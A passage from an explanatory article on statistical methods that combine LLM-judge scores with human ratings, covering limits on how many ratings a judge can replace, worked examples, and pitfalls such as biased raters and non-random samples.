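then *r*² is at most 0.5. No unbiased method can then make *n* human ratings do the work of more than 2*n*, however many answers the judge scores. The proof assumes that the true scores and the judge's verdicts are both yes or no, that people rate a random sample, and that the method uses only the scores and not the content of the questions. For judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit, but only for PPI.

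Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. How much the judge helps depends on which ten answers it misgrades.

| The judge's ten mistakes | *r*² | 100 ratings do the work of |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects ten right answers | 0.44 | 180 |
| Rejects five right answers, accepts five wrong ones | 0.20 | 125 |
| Accepts ten wrong answers | – | 100 |

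In the last row, the judge accepts everything, so its verdicts contain no information even though 90% of them are correct. In the middle row, the judge accepts exactly 90 answers and so gives the right overall score, but it still saves few human ratings because the evaluator needs them to discover that the judge's mistakes cancel out.

When Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench, the savings were often well below the limit. With yes-or-no verdicts, the possible savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities increased the savings, but they stayed below a factor of two for systems about as good as the judge.

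The limit is higher when judging is clearly easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, for example, the limit rises from two to four. A judge with a gold answer can make far fewer mistakes than the system. Suppose such a judge is right 98% of the time, like Goloburda and colleagues' judge, and scores a system that is right 60% of the time. If the judge's mistakes are evenly split between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, *r*² is about 0.92, and 100 human ratings combined with the judge's scores give about the same precision as 1,200 human ratings alone. But someone first has to write the gold answers. When a strong new system answers questions that have no gold answers, evaluators should expect to save at most half of the ratings.

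These corrections also need new human ratings for each system, because a judge may overrate one system and underrate another. They reduce the number of ratings needed per system, but the total still grows with the number of systems.

### What the corrections can't repair

All of these methods treat human ratings as the truth. Suppose 60% of a system's answers are supported by their passages, and raters accept all of those plus a quarter of the unsupported ones. Human ratings then average 70%. Adding more ratings and automatic scores brings the corrected estimate closer to 70% and narrows the interval around it, but the true figure is still 60%. An automatic judge that correctly accepts 60% would seem ten points too strict, and the method would wrongly adjust its estimate upward.

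Such errors can be common even among selected raters. Kasner and colleagues checked 108 error annotations from crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test and judged only 49 fully correct. The models' annotations were about as poor.

The corrections also fail if the rated answers differ from the rest. Suppose half of a system's answers are long, and the judge scores short answers 5 points too high and long ones 20 points too high. Its average error is 12.5 points. If people rate only short answers because those are quicker to read, the correction subtracts 5 points and leaves the score 7.5 points too high. The same problem can arise if raters skip difficult items, or if the ratings are old and users now ask different questions. It also arises if developers adjust the judge's prompt after looking at the rated answers, because the judge will then make fewer mistakes on those answers than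 on the rest. Arawjo therefore advises developers to tune the judge on separate data.

The sample has to be random, but it doesn't need the same share of every kind of answer. People can rate more of the answers the judge handles badly, as long as the calculation weights each rating according to how likely that answer was to enter the sample. In one of Kim's examples, the judge's *r*² is 0.8 for 500 answers and 0.3 for another 500. To match the precision of 200 human ratings, people have to rate 33 answers from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in all. Rating the same share of both groups would take about 101 ratings.
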